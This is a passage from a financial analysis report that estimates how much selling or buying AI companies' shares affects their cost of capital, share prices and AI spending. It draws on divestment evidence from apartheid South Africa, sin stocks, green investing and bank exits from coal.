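Buying shares leaves fewer for other investors only until the buyer sells, so a purchase's effect on the price depends on how long it is expected to last. Van Binsbergen and colleagues calculate that, per dollar initially spent, a purchase expected to last a year raises the price about 50 times as much as one expected to last a week.

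Other investors can't tell how long someone who buys $10,000 of shares will keep them, so the price change on the first day may differ from the later effect. The company's decisions probably depend more on the average price over months or years. When the buyer sells, the effect should reverse.

If a large fund credibly promises to buy AI shares next year, their price could rise before the fund buys any, as can happen when governments announce share purchases in advance. Dividing that rise by the fund's purchases so far would give an infinite m, even though the promised purchases caused the rise.

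### A $10,000 purchase in a $4 trillion company

Suppose the company has 8 billion shares at $500 each, and someone buys 20 to keep. The low case uses the textbook elasticity. The middle case uses the rough calculation for a lasting purchase, whose result is close to both the 0.37 from recent index additions and the typical measured value of 0.5. The high case is close to Haddad and colleagues' estimates.

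| Case | Elasticity | m | Average rise in market value | Equivalent chance of a one-cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 0.0002 | $2 | 1 in 40 million |
| Middle | 2 | 0.5 | $5,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| High | 0.4 | 2.5 | $25,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

A one-cent rise in the share price would add $80 million to this company's value, so a purchase with a 1 in 16,000 chance of causing that rise would add $5,000 on average.

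The online commenter's guess about Microsoft implies an m of about 250, which is a hundred times the high case. The low case is also a poor guide for someone who buys and holds. The middle value of 0.5 seems more reasonable, but m could easily be five times higher or lower, especially for the largest AI companies, where the evidence is weakest.

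## Converting a price change into a cost of capital

If expected profits stay the same, a rise in the share price lowers the return that new buyers can expect. How much the return falls depends on how long they have to wait for the money.

A share's duration is the percentage by which its price rises when the return investors require falls by one percentage point. It roughly equals the average number of years until the share's payments arrive, with each payment weighted by its present value. To convert a price change into a change in return, divide by the duration:

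Fall in required return ≈ percentage rise in price ÷ duration

A $100 share that pays $10 a year forever has a duration of about 10 years, so a 1% price rise lowers the return by about 10 basis points. With a duration of 40 years, the same price rise lowers the return by 2.5 basis points.

*Duration-Based Stock Valuation* (van Binsbergen, 2020) shows that if dividends grow at a steady rate, duration equals the share price divided by next year's dividend. US companies have paid out 2% to 3% of their share price a year in recent decades, which gives a duration of 33 to 50 years. Van Binsbergen considers 20 to 50 years reasonable for the whole market.

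Other methods and years give very different durations. *Implied Equity Duration* (Dechow, Sloan and Soliman, 2004) forecasts ten years of payments from a company's accounts and assumes level payments after that. It gives 10 years for Alaska Air in 1999, and its figures imply about 23 years for Amazon, which was losing money at the time. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (Li and Wang, 2023) calculates 175 years for the whole market at the peak of the dot-com boom, when the next year's dividends were only 0.57% of its value. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so their durations are especially uncertain. The examples below assume 40 years.

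Dividing by duration works only if the change in return is permanent. If a share falls by 1% and everyone expects it to recover within a year, whoever buys it earns an extra percentage point that year and nothing extra afterwards. Selling AI shares and never buying them back is closer to the permanent case.

### A model of investors who refuse some shares

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) presented the first market model of this kind. In the model, green investors refuse to own polluting companies, so fewer people share the risk of owning them. Those people pay less for the shares, which raises the companies' cost of capital. A polluter cleans up if the higher cost of capital hurts it more than cleaning up would. With realistic numbers, green investors needed to control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter would reform, and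 they controlled at most 10%.

Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2025, reduce the problem to a short formula. Their investors like high average returns, dislike risk and invest for a single period. The model works as follows:

1. At first all investors are alike, and each holds the same mix of all shares.
2. Investors who own a fraction γ of all wealth decide to refuse the targeted shares. They sell them and hold only other shares.
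3. Everyone else now has to own all the targeted shares. Each of them holds more than before, by a fraction γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 2%, they hold about 2.04% more.
4. The extra shares add risk, so these investors want a higher return. But they have also sold other shares to the refusers, and this removes the risk that the two groups of shares have in common. They need extra pay only for the risk that is left.
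5. The price of the targeted shares falls until their expected return is high enough to persuade these investors to hold them.

The resulting change in the cost of capital, measured as the gap between the targeted shares and the others, is:

Change ≈ market risk premium × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk premium | The yearly return investors expect from shares beyond that of a safe investment | 6% |
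| V | The targeted companies' share of the stock market's value | 27% |
| γ | The fraction of wealth whose owners refuse the targeted shares | 2% |
| ρ | The correlation between the returns of the targeted shares and the others | 0.93 |

The term 1 − ρ² is the fraction of the variance in the targeted shares' returns that the other shares don't account for. At a correlation of 0.93, it is about 0.135.

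For the baseline, Berk and van Binsbergen took the US companies in a broad FTSE index and targeted those that FTSE left out of its FTSE4Good index, which selects companies on social and environmental grounds. Funds that invest on such grounds hold 2% of mutual fund money. With these inputs, the formula gives a change of 0.44 basis points, which would raise a cost of capital of 8% to 8.0044%.

The result is small largely because the two groups of shares are highly correlated. If they were uncorrelated, it would be 3.3 basis points. In practice, as van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, some investors will hold more of the shunned shares "for almost no inducement."

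Estimates of γ vary a lot. The highest, around 33%, come from industry groups that promote this kind of investing, and they raise the result to about 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a narrower group of targets, the companies that no socially conscious mutual fund held. These companies made up 18% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, which gives 0.79 basis points when γ is 2%.

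They conclude that refusers would have to own over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The formula gives an effect of 100 basis points when γ is about 82%, so their standard for "significant" seems to be roughly one percentage point.

### What happened when companies joined a social index

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against the FTSE4Good index's membership from 2002 to 2021. If many investors refuse companies outside the index, a company's price should rise when it joins and fall when it leaves.

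The average reaction was 24 basis points (0.24%), and they could not distinguish it from zero. With a duration of 40 years, this would be a change of 0.6 basis points in the cost of capital, close to the 0.44 that the model predicts. The difference they found between the average returns of companies inside and outside the index was very close to zero, and its sign varied between versions of the test.

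The test could easily miss even a large effect per dollar, because little money tracked the index. Vanguard's fund, the biggest one tracking it, had $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion. When a company joined the index, this fund would have bought about 0.03% of its shares. Even if each dollar of purchases raised the company's value by 50 cents, the price would have risen by less than two basis points. Other funds may have bought at the same time, but all index funds of this type together held only a little over $200 billion. The test therefore supports the claim that socially conscious investors had little effect on the cost of capital in those years, but it is weak evidence about the price multiplier m.

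Islamic investment rules provide a similar test, with less uniform results. They bar some investors from owning companies that, for example, have too much debt. Qadi, Sharma and Medda (2026), in *The Price of Permission*, studied a 2023 change in two rulebooks that made 313 US companies acceptable, and found no reliable effect on prices. In Malaysia, where a public authority publishes the official list, shares of companies added to it gained about 1.8 percentage points more than those of similar companies over ten trading days. This result holds only for shares that trade often enough, and the researchers could not identify who bought them. They explain the difference by suggesting that permission affects prices when the restricted investors have a lot of money and are ready to trade.

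### The formula applied to AI shares

AI companies make up much more of the market than the targets in the baseline. Axios' *Goldman Sachs launches AI-free index* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that they were about 45% of the S&P 500's value in February. Using a wider definition and July prices, the broker comparison site BestBrokers counted 218 companies worth $42.4 trillion, or 62% of the index, according to Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* (2026). Makers of chips and other hardware alone were 18%.

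The correlation is much harder to estimate. The best available stand-in for AI shares is the Magnificent Seven technology companies, which include Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet but also Apple and Tesla. In Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping U.S. equity markets* (2026), their correlation with a version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally was almost 100% in the second half of 2025 and had turned negative by the end of March 2026. According to Catenaa's *Link Between S&P 500 And Magnificent 7 Stocks Turns Negative* (2026), it had been lower only once since 2016.

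Correlations over a few months swing like this, and a long-term investor should care more about the average over years. Berk and van Binsbergen used five years of returns. A value of 0.8 for AI shares is a guess between the extremes. The table shows how much the result depends on this value, holding the risk premium at 6% and γ at 2%.

| AI companies' share of the market | ρ = 0.93 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0 |
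|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (chips and hardware) | 0.3 basis points | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 45% (Goldman Sachs) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 62% (BestBrokers) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

With the middle values, the change is 2 basis points, more than four times the original baseline. Refusers would need to own about half the market, rather than 82%, to raise AI companies' cost of capital by one percentage point.

The true γ for AI is probably far below 2%, though some investors do want to avoid particular companies. The Next Web's *New ‘Ex-Elon’ ETFs let investors track the market while skipping Musk’s companies* (2026) describes plans for two funds that copy popular indexes without Tesla and SpaceX. Goldman's AI-free index is for clients who want less exposure to AI for financial reasons. In the model, an investor who avoids AI shares for those reasons raises the companies' cost of capital as much as one who fears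 extinction. If γ is 0.1%, the middle estimate falls to a tenth of a basis point.

### From basis points to cents per dollar

A change of 0.44 basis points may be close to nothing for the question Berk and van Binsbergen asked, which was whether divestment has changed what companies do. Someone deciding whether to sell $10,000 of shares needs to know the effect per dollar sold, which Berk and van Binsbergen's formula also gives after some extra arithmetic.

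Suppose the targeted companies are worth $1 trillion and the refusers sell their 2%, or $20 billion. The required return rises by 0.44 basis points. With a duration of 40 years, the price falls by 40 × 0.0044%, or 0.176%. This lowers the companies' value by $1.76 billion, or about 9 cents per dollar of shares sold.

Suppose AI companies are worth $30 trillion and the middle values apply. The refusers sell $600 billion of shares, the return rises by 2 basis points, and the price falls by 0.8%. The companies lose about $240 billion in value, or 40 cents per dollar sold.

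The calculation simplifies when γ is small:

m ≈ market risk premium × V × (1 − ρ²) × duration

For AI this is 0.06 × 0.45 × 0.36 × 40, or about 0.39. The result doesn't depend on the fraction of refusers, so a single person's sale has about the same effect per dollar as a campaign's. If one person sells $10,000 of AI shares, the required return rises by about one thirty-millionth of a basis point. Applied to $30 trillion of shares over 40 years, that increase lowers their combined value by about $4,000.

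So a negligible change in the cost of capital is compatible with an m close to 0.5, the middle value from the research on demand elasticity. The match is partly luck, because the entries in the table correspond to values of m between 0.06 and 1.5, and m is also proportional to the assumed duration. With a duration of 20 years, the middle estimate is 20 cents per dollar. If the seller buys the shares back after a year, as other investors expect, it is about one cent.

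### Assumptions that could change the result

In the model, everyone except the refusers will buy more of the targeted shares if the return is good enough. Index funds won't, because they hold each company in proportion to its size. If index funds own half of the market and refusers own 2%, only the investors who own the remaining 48% can buy what the refusers sell. The term γ/(1 − γ) becomes 0.02/0.48, which roughly doubles the effect. For AI shares, m would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

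Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, build a model that includes index funds and find a much larger effect than earlier calculations. Slides on an earlier version of the paper give an example in which green investors own 30% of the market, index funds 50% and active investors 20%. The green investors gradually exclude the most polluting 10% of companies over ten years. The excluded companies' cost of capital rises by 20 basis points and their share price falls by 5.6%. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would give a rise of only about 3.5 basis points if these companies were 10% of the market by value and had a correlation of 0.93 with the rest. Since the green investors sell 30% of the companies' shares, the 5.6% fall means the companies lose about 19 cents of market value per dollar of shares sold.

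In that example, most of the price fall comes early because investors foresee the later sales. Berk and van Binsbergen's model has only one period, so it can't show this, or what happens if refusers change their minds or active investors gradually replace index funds. Multiplying its result by a duration of 40 years assumes that the gap in returns will persist indefinitely.

Their formula also leaves out a term for volatility, because the targeted shares in their data were about as volatile as the market. AI shares may well be more volatile. If their returns varied 1.5 times as much as the market's, the effect would be 2.25 (1.5²) times as large.

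Counting only the S&P 500 pushes the estimate too high. Investors also own foreign shares, bonds, houses and private companies, which helps them spread the risk of owning AI shares. If AI companies make up 45% of the index but only 20% of everything investors own, m falls from about 0.4 to 0.17, with the other values unchanged.

Berk and van Binsbergen give two reasons why divestment has so little effect: shares are easy to replace with other shares, and the targeted companies make up less than half of the economy. Both reasons are weaker for AI as a whole, since a portfolio without AI companies leaves out around half of the US market, but stronger for a single AI company. If a company makes up 5% of the market, has a correlation of 0.6 with the rest and is as volatile as the market, m is about 0.08. If it is twice as volatile as the market, m is about 0.3.

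## Checking the estimate against past divestment and green investing

Investors have avoided groups of companies before, including those that did business in South Africa under apartheid, makers of alcohol and tobacco, and heavy polluters. These campaigns moved far more money than one person can, so their effects should be easier to detect. But laws, profits and public opinion were changing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the investors achieved.

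### The boycott of South Africa

Opponents of apartheid pressed companies to leave South Africa and urged investors to shun those that stayed. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined how markets reacted when legislatures or shareholders announced new pressure, and when companies announced that they were leaving. They found little effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left, so some institutions may have been avoiding those shares before.

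The researchers attribute this to how little business these companies did in South Africa. Suppose a company earned 1% of its profits there, and investors expected the boycott to cost it half of that. Its value should fall by 0.5%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily price changes. The company could also end the boycott cheaply by leaving the country. Nvidia could not cheaply end a boycott by leaving AI, because AI chips are most of its business.

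Like the FTSE4Good result, this result is weak evidence about the price multiplier m, because investors may have sold few shares. They may also have expected the pressure and sold before the announcements.

### Alcohol, tobacco and gambling

Some investors have for decades avoided shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, often called sin stocks. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, compared these companies with others in similar industries. From 1980 to 2006, institutions owned about 23% of the sin companies' shares and 28% of the comparison companies' shares. Mutual funds held as many sin stocks as one would expect, so the gap came from institutions such as pension funds and universities, which are more exposed to public criticism. If sin stocks had just been bad investments, mutual funds should have avoided them too.

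Sin stocks were also priced 15–20% lower than stocks of companies with similar characteristics, relative to measures such as the accounting value of their assets. From 1965 to 2006, they returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than the comparison companies, or 3% a year, after Hong and Kacperczyk adjusted for four known influences on returns. Without tobacco companies, which may have done unexpectedly well in lawsuits, the difference was still 2.5% a year. The difference was about the same in Canada and seven European markets, though the estimate was less certain.

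This effect is much larger than the models in the previous section predict. The missing institutions would have owned about 5% of the shares, so if their absence caused the whole discount, m was between 3 and 4, above the high case of 2.5. In 2001, investors with some kind of social screen managed about 12% of professionally managed money. If all of them refused sin stocks, and sin stocks made up 3% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of less than one basis point.

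Later researchers found another explanation for the high returns. Profitable companies that invest little have tended to earn high returns whatever they sell, and many sin stocks fit that description. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes a study by Richey, which found that sin stocks earned an extra 2.5% to 2.9% a year after the usual adjustments, but only 0.1% after also adjusting for profitability and investment. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, also found that such traits fully account for the returns. In Japan, sin stocks had no reliable extra return.

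But a company that pays more for capital should approve only its most profitable projects. A successful boycott would therefore itself raise profitability and lower investment, so adjusting for them may remove part of the boycott's effect. Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, argue that investors do earn a premium for the risk of boycotts, and that its size changes with the wealth of socially responsible investors. Given this dispute, the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

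Even a real discount may not have held these companies back much. Hong and Kacperczyk found that the companies relied more on debt than similar companies did, probably because lenders attract less public attention than shareholders. A company that can borrow on normal terms has less need to sell shares at a discount.

### What green and brown companies pay for capital

Economists call companies that do little environmental damage green and heavy polluters brown. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the cost of capital can differ between two such groups. The researchers collected the figures that managers give in conference calls with investors, rather than estimating the cost of capital from share prices. Nestlé, for example, gave its cost of capital as 7.5% in 2006.

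Gormsen and colleagues searched calls from 2002 to 2022 for keywords and read 110,000 paragraphs by hand, according to slides on the same research. This produced about 3,200 observations from 1,200 companies in 20 countries. The comparison between green and brown companies uses 729 of these, all in the United States or Europe, that had an environmental score from the rating company MSCI. Each year, the researchers split the companies at the middle score and compared the average cost of capital in the two halves.

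Until 2016 the two halves had almost the same cost of capital. Since then, green companies' cost of capital has been about one percentage point lower on average, and by 2023 the gap had reached two points. The gap remains when the researchers account for company size, debt and market risk, or use a different measure of greenness. They also used an algorithm to select predictors of a company's cost of capital after 2016 from more than 150 characteristics. Only market risk and debt were stronger predictors than the environmental score.

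They then compared divisions within companies. Of the 200 largest energy and utility companies, 53 had published a separate cost of capital for different divisions, including BP, Shell and TotalEnergies. Since 2016, these companies have applied a rate about one percentage point lower to green divisions, such as wind and solar power, than to fossil fuel divisions. This comparison is useful because the same managers set both rates. But a wind farm that sells its power under a long contract may simply be a safer investment than an oil field. The few figures from before 2016 show no gap, though they are too imprecise to rule one out.

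Companies that mention their cost of capital on calls tend to be large, and they choose when to mention it. This would distort the comparison only if green and brown companies changed those choices differently around 2016.

### Why the gap appeared

Investor demand is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. The gap grew almost in step with the money in sustainable funds, but their correlation of 0.95 adds little evidence, because any two things that rose steadily after 2016 would be highly correlated.

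The gap appeared shortly after governments signed the Paris Agreement on climate change. Investors who expect carbon taxes or stricter rules will see brown projects as riskier and want a higher return from them, even if they don't care about pollution. The gap could therefore have appeared without anyone refusing to hold brown shares.

Managers may also have lowered their estimates of the return that shareholders require on green projects because they had heard for years that green finance is cheap, even if the market changed little. Gormsen and colleagues cite a survey in which 21% of finance academics agreed that socially and environmentally minded companies have a lower cost of capital, 23% disagreed and 55% were unsure. If experts can't tell, managers' estimates may reflect popular opinion as much as what investors require. Gormsen and colleagues also found no reliable gap between green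 and brown divisions in costs of capital that come from regulators. This fits the explanation that managers' beliefs caused the gap in their own figures, although regulated businesses differ in other ways too.

Companies make green decisions for several reasons. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Does Green Capital Lead to Green Decisions* reports a survey of corporate finance staff in which 36% of respondents made them for reasons such as the company's mission, brand or employees, and 24% because of regulation.

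Gormsen and colleagues don't claim to know which cause of the gap matters most, and its size suggests that investor demand is not the only one. The table compares the gap with other estimates of how much a company's cost of capital rises when investors avoid it.

| Estimate | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline, with 2% of investors refusing | 0.44 |
| The same formula, with 25% refusing | 7 |
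| Discount on sin stocks, converted with a duration of 40 years | about 40 to 50 |
| Gap that companies state, average since 2016 | 100 |
| Gap that companies state, 2023 | 200 |

The 25% in the second row is roughly the fraction of the world's managed money that Gormsen and colleagues say is in sustainable funds. Even if all those funds avoided brown shares, the formula would explain only about a fourteenth of the average gap. Either the formula greatly understates the effect of avoiding brown shares, or most of the gap has other causes.

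Under both possibilities, m is within about a factor of three of this report's middle estimate of 0.5. Suppose a quarter of investors sold their brown shares and this caused the whole gap of one percentage point. With a duration of 40 years, the price would fall by roughly 40%, and m would be about 1.6 (40 / 25). If the sales caused only a tenth of the gap, m would be about 0.16. Many sustainable funds still hold some brown shares, so investors probably sold fewer shares than this assumes, and m would be higher for the same change in price.

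The gap is still modest by the standards of climate policy. Gormsen and colleagues cite calculations that it would have to be 6 to 10 percentage points to match the effect of a carbon tax of $50 to $100 a ton.

### Whether companies pollute less when funds sell

A higher cost of capital affects the climate only if it changes what companies do. Gormsen and colleagues found that in sectors where the cost-of-capital gap was one percentage point wider, companies promised to cut their emissions by about 10% more. But companies can easily promise cuts without making them. They are also slow to adjust the hurdle rates they use to make decisions, so much of any real effect may not have happened yet.

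In *The effects of mutual fund decarbonization on stock prices and carbon emissions*, Rohleder, Wilkens and Zink looked at emissions directly. They identified the American and European funds that were doing the most to reduce their portfolios' emissions, then added up these funds' sales of each company's shares. Companies whose shares these funds sold heavily saw their share prices fall, and later reduced their emissions compared with companies the funds had not sold. Macro Hive's *Does ESG Investing Force Dirty Companies to Change* adds that high emitters the funds had not sold increased their emissions.

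This result is the best support for the view that selling shares can change a company's behaviour. Its main weakness is that funds choose what to sell. A coal company in decline would attract sellers, lose value and burn less coal even if the sales had no effect on it. Rohleder and colleagues tried to account for this, but companies differ in ways that are hard to measure. In a project description, the DFG, Germany's main research funding agency, calls their study an exception in a field with hardly any empirical findings.

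Other research gives reasons for doubt. *Imposing Sustainability Disclosure on Investors* (Dai 2026) found that the portfolios of funds that claimed to be sustainable became about 10% less polluting after the European Union required funds to disclose more about sustainability. Most of the reduction came from changes in what the funds held, and there was only some indication that companies cut their emissions. If a fund sells its shares in a steelmaker to another investor, the fund's portfolio becomes cleaner, but the steelmaker may pollute as much as before.

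Max Carpendale reviewed studies of divestment for Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal charities. The studies generally found that share prices fell briefly but gave little evidence of lasting effects. Economists disagreed about how much of the fall remains after six months.

The price can also fall without anyone selling. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) found that when promises to divest from fossil fuels spread widely online, the shares of all high emitters fell, including those of companies that nobody had divested from. The promises may have convinced other investors that stricter laws were coming or that the industry was losing public support. If so, dividing the fall in price by the value of the shares sold would greatly overstate m for someone who sells quietly.

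### When expensive capital makes a polluter dirtier

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that brown companies' environmental impact got considerably worse when their financing became more expensive. The studies above assume the opposite, that a company with a higher cost of capital will do less harm. Cheaper financing for green companies hardly changed their impact.

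Cleaner equipment usually costs money now and pays off later, which may be why a polluter short of capital keeps using the equipment it has. Green companies have little pollution left to cut. Hartzmark and Shue point out that a 1% change in emissions at a brown company can matter more than a 100% change at a typical green one. For example, if a cement maker emits a million tons of carbon dioxide a year and a software company emits 5,000, a 1% increase at the cement maker adds 10,000 tons, twice the software company's total.

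The outcome also depends on where investors move their money. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, a website about investment research, Hartzmark and Shue compare investors who leave a dirty industry with investors who stay and choose its cleaner companies. In the calculations Hartzmark and Shue consider most relevant, one strategy lowers total emissions and the other raises them.

These results measure how harmful companies are, so they don't show that expensive capital leads companies to spend more. They fit the usual assumption that companies with less money invest less, and the investment these companies gave up would probably have reduced pollution.

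### Banks that stopped lending to coal

A company loses no funding when an investor sells its shares on the exchange, but it does when a bank refuses it a loan. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied what happened when banks around the world decided to lend less to coal companies or to stop altogether. These banks had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt.

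The coal industry was also struggling for other reasons, so Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country. Some had long relationships with banks that later adopted strict policies, and others with banks that didn't. These relationships began before the policies, so they should be unrelated to how badly a company was doing later. Green and Vallee also checked that the more exposed companies had not already been borrowing less.

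A company that was one standard deviation more exposed to the policies (roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth) raised 20% less debt a year. There was little sign that other banks replaced the lost loans, or that the companies sold shares instead. After 2015, coal power plants whose owners were one standard deviation more exposed were 41% more likely to close in a given year. Among a smaller group with emissions data, plants that stayed open also polluted less. In 2020, Whitehaven Coal's finance chief described the company's banking relationships as strong, but by 2023 said that coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to attract money.

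This is the clearest case in which withholding money from an industry reduced its activity, but the argument is incomplete. Borrowing fell mainly among mining companies, whereas the facilities that closed were power plants. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies could still borrow for projects other than coal. If so, the policies may have shifted these companies' money away from coal without reducing the total. Five banks also account for most of the variation behind the estimates, so something unusual about those banks' customers could affect the result.

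The draft estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of emissions, but the published estimate is 0.62 gigatons. According to the draft, the true reduction could be about half as large as its figures, because other power plants have to replace the lost electricity.

Other attempts to cut off lending failed. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, a form of coal mining that blasts away the tops of mountains. On average, lending and mining changed little, perhaps because many banks announced the policies mainly to improve their image. Green and Vallee also cite a study of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed some banks to drop certain customers. The affected borrowers replaced all the money with loans from new lenders, since few banks were involved and plenty of others could step in.

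Displacement (d in the formula) was close to 1 in Operation Choke Point and much lower for coal. The main difference seems to be how many lenders refused and whether they kept their word.

### What carries over to AI

Green and Vallee expect refusals to work best when companies depend on outside money, have trouble finding new providers and face refusals from many of their existing ones. A large listed technology company that pays for data centres from its profits is very unlike a coal company on all three points. Frontier labs depend on outside money, but Anthropic's public offering suggests that the most successful ones can find it easily. An investor who refuses to join such an offering is more like a single bank in Operation Choke Point.

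The gap between green and brown companies applies only partly to AI. It shows that managers can start using a different cost of capital within a few years, at least when public attitudes and expected laws change along with investor demand. Selling $10,000 of AI shares directly changes only investor demand. The climate evidence therefore can't justify multiplying the effect of that sale by about 230, the ratio of the stated gap to Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline.

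Sin stocks offer some evidence of how long an effect might last, since some institutions avoided them for decades and other investors may never have fully taken their place. But AI companies make up a much larger part of the market than the companies those institutions avoided, so fewer investors are likely to avoid AI companies for long.

A lab with less money would probably train fewer or smaller models, but it might also cut safety research first, just as polluters in Hartzmark and Shue's study seem to have given up cleaner equipment. That study covers pollution, so it can't show whether labs would do the same. An investor who cares mainly about safety should still consider the effect on safety research separately from the effect on total spending.

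The formula assumes that buying shares has an equal and opposite effect to selling them, but there are some reasons to doubt this. Almost all of the clear effects in the evidence come from withdrawing money. A coal company that loses its loans may have to close a plant, but a company that already has enough money doesn't have to build anything when investors offer more. Hartzmark and Shue found a similar imbalance, with companies responding much more to expensive capital than to cheap capital, though they compared different kinds of companies.

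A university that announces it will sell its AI shares may also influence lawmakers, other investors and people considering a job at a lab. Buyers usually don't announce their purchases, so buying is unlikely to win the companies an equal amount of public support. When trades are private, it is reasonable to assume that buying and selling have similar effects on the price, but the company's response could still differ. If a lab is already building data centres as fast as it can get chips and electricity, extra money may add little to its spending, while losing the same amount could force it to cancel a project.

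## Estimating whether AI companies spend more when their shares rise

The spending response b is zero unless a company's managers or lenders act on a higher share price. The company might sell new shares, borrow on better terms, buy other companies with its shares or pay its staff in shares. Its managers may also change their plans because their own pay or jobs depend on the price.

Three of these five channels involve issuing shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to issue new shares equal to 2% of its existing shares each year, and doesn't change that plan when its share price rises. If its market value rises by 1%, or $1 billion, a year's new shares are worth $2.02 billion instead of $2 billion. The company gains $20 million, or 2 cents per extra dollar of market value. The yearly gain per extra dollar therefore equals the fraction of its shares that the company issues in a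 year. This fraction is negative for a company that buys back more shares than it issues.

The company gains this amount in every year that the price stays higher. The estimates of b below are therefore yearly too.

### Selling new shares

In June 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to raise $80 billion from shareholders, mainly to pay for AI infrastructure and staff taxes (Alphabet, 2026). It would sell $30 billion in public offerings, $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and up to $40 billion gradually on the stock exchange. The total grew to about $85 billion, the largest share sale in history at the time, according to *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). This was about 2% of Alphabet's value of roughly $4 trillion.

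Alphabet set the size of each sale in dollars, so a higher share price mostly lets it issue fewer shares for the same cash, rather than raise the extra 2 cents or so per dollar of market value calculated above. Berkshire agreed to pay $351.81 for each Class A share. According to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), those shares closed at $283.82 on 29 October. At that price, Alphabet would have to issue 24% more shares to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but AI spending would fall only if managers disliked this enough to raise less money.

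Rijo (2026) reports in *AI's debt bill* that Meta has sold $37.5 billion of new shares and prepared to sell up to $60 billion more. A company in this position may well sell more shares when its share price is high and wait when it is low, which would make b larger than the simple arithmetic suggests.

### Borrowing on better terms

Lenders care about a company's share price because shareholders lose their money first. A company worth $1 trillion that owes $100 billion can lose a lot of value before its lenders are in danger. It could also sell shares to repay them.

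Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the cloud company Oracle had issued about $194 billion of bonds in 2026 by early August (Prior 2026, *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels*). In late October Microsoft reportedly planned to raise about $25 billion in its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years (Azhar 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Two weeks later Meta sold €9 billion of bonds, after investors had ordered €53 billion. The interest rates ranged from 4.3% for bonds due in 2031 to 6.4% for those due in 2065.

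Some of the outside money doesn't appear as bonds. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Meta will put in 20% and rent the buildings when they are ready, leaving its partners to raise about $33 billion.

A higher share price probably saves a company little interest. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $45 billion of new dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). If a 10% higher share price, which would add $400 billion to Alphabet's market value, had lowered the interest rate on all these notes by 0.05 percentage points, Alphabet would save about $40 million a year, or a hundredth of a cent per extra dollar of market value.

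The effect on how much a company can borrow might be larger. Alphabet owed a little over $100 billion in June, or about 2.5 cents per dollar of market value. If it kept debt at that fraction, each extra dollar of market value would lead it to borrow another 2.5 cents, though only once.

Alphabet doesn't seem to follow such a rule. It had raised most of that debt within a year, so the fraction had recently been far lower. On 2 November, four days after its shares fell by more than 12%, it opened another bond sale, this time in euros. Alphabet is so profitable that its lenders probably look more at its profits than at its share price.

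### Buying companies with shares

SpaceX paid for the AI coding company Cursor in shares, using cash only where someone was owed a fraction of a share. It signed the deal days after its public offering in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*) and completed it on 14 August. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, calculates that Cursor's shareholders and staff received about 391 million shares, or 3% of SpaceX's total. The agreed value of $60 billion also covers options and shares that Cursor's staff had not yet earned.

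The number of shares SpaceX issued depended on its average share price over the seven trading days before completion. If that price had been 10% higher, SpaceX would have issued about 36 million fewer shares but would have had no more cash. When SpaceX announced the deal, its shares were more than 56% above their offer price, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Such a high price may make managers keener to buy companies. It's hard to know whether it did here, because SpaceX and Cursor had been training AI models together since April.

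The $60 billion is also a poor measure of how much the deal adds to AI spending. It went to Cursor's owners in SpaceX shares, and none of it paid for chips. Cursor had complained that a lack of computing power held back its models, and SpaceX can now provide that computing power. But SpaceX could have used it for its own models or rented it to someone else. An estimate of b should count only what the combined company spends beyond what the two would have spent separately.

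### Paying staff in shares

Alphabet recorded $8.6 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). At that rate it gives staff about $35 billion of shares a year, or 0.9% of its market value. If it keeps each employee's pay the same, each extra dollar of market value therefore saves it about 0.9 cents' worth of shares a year.

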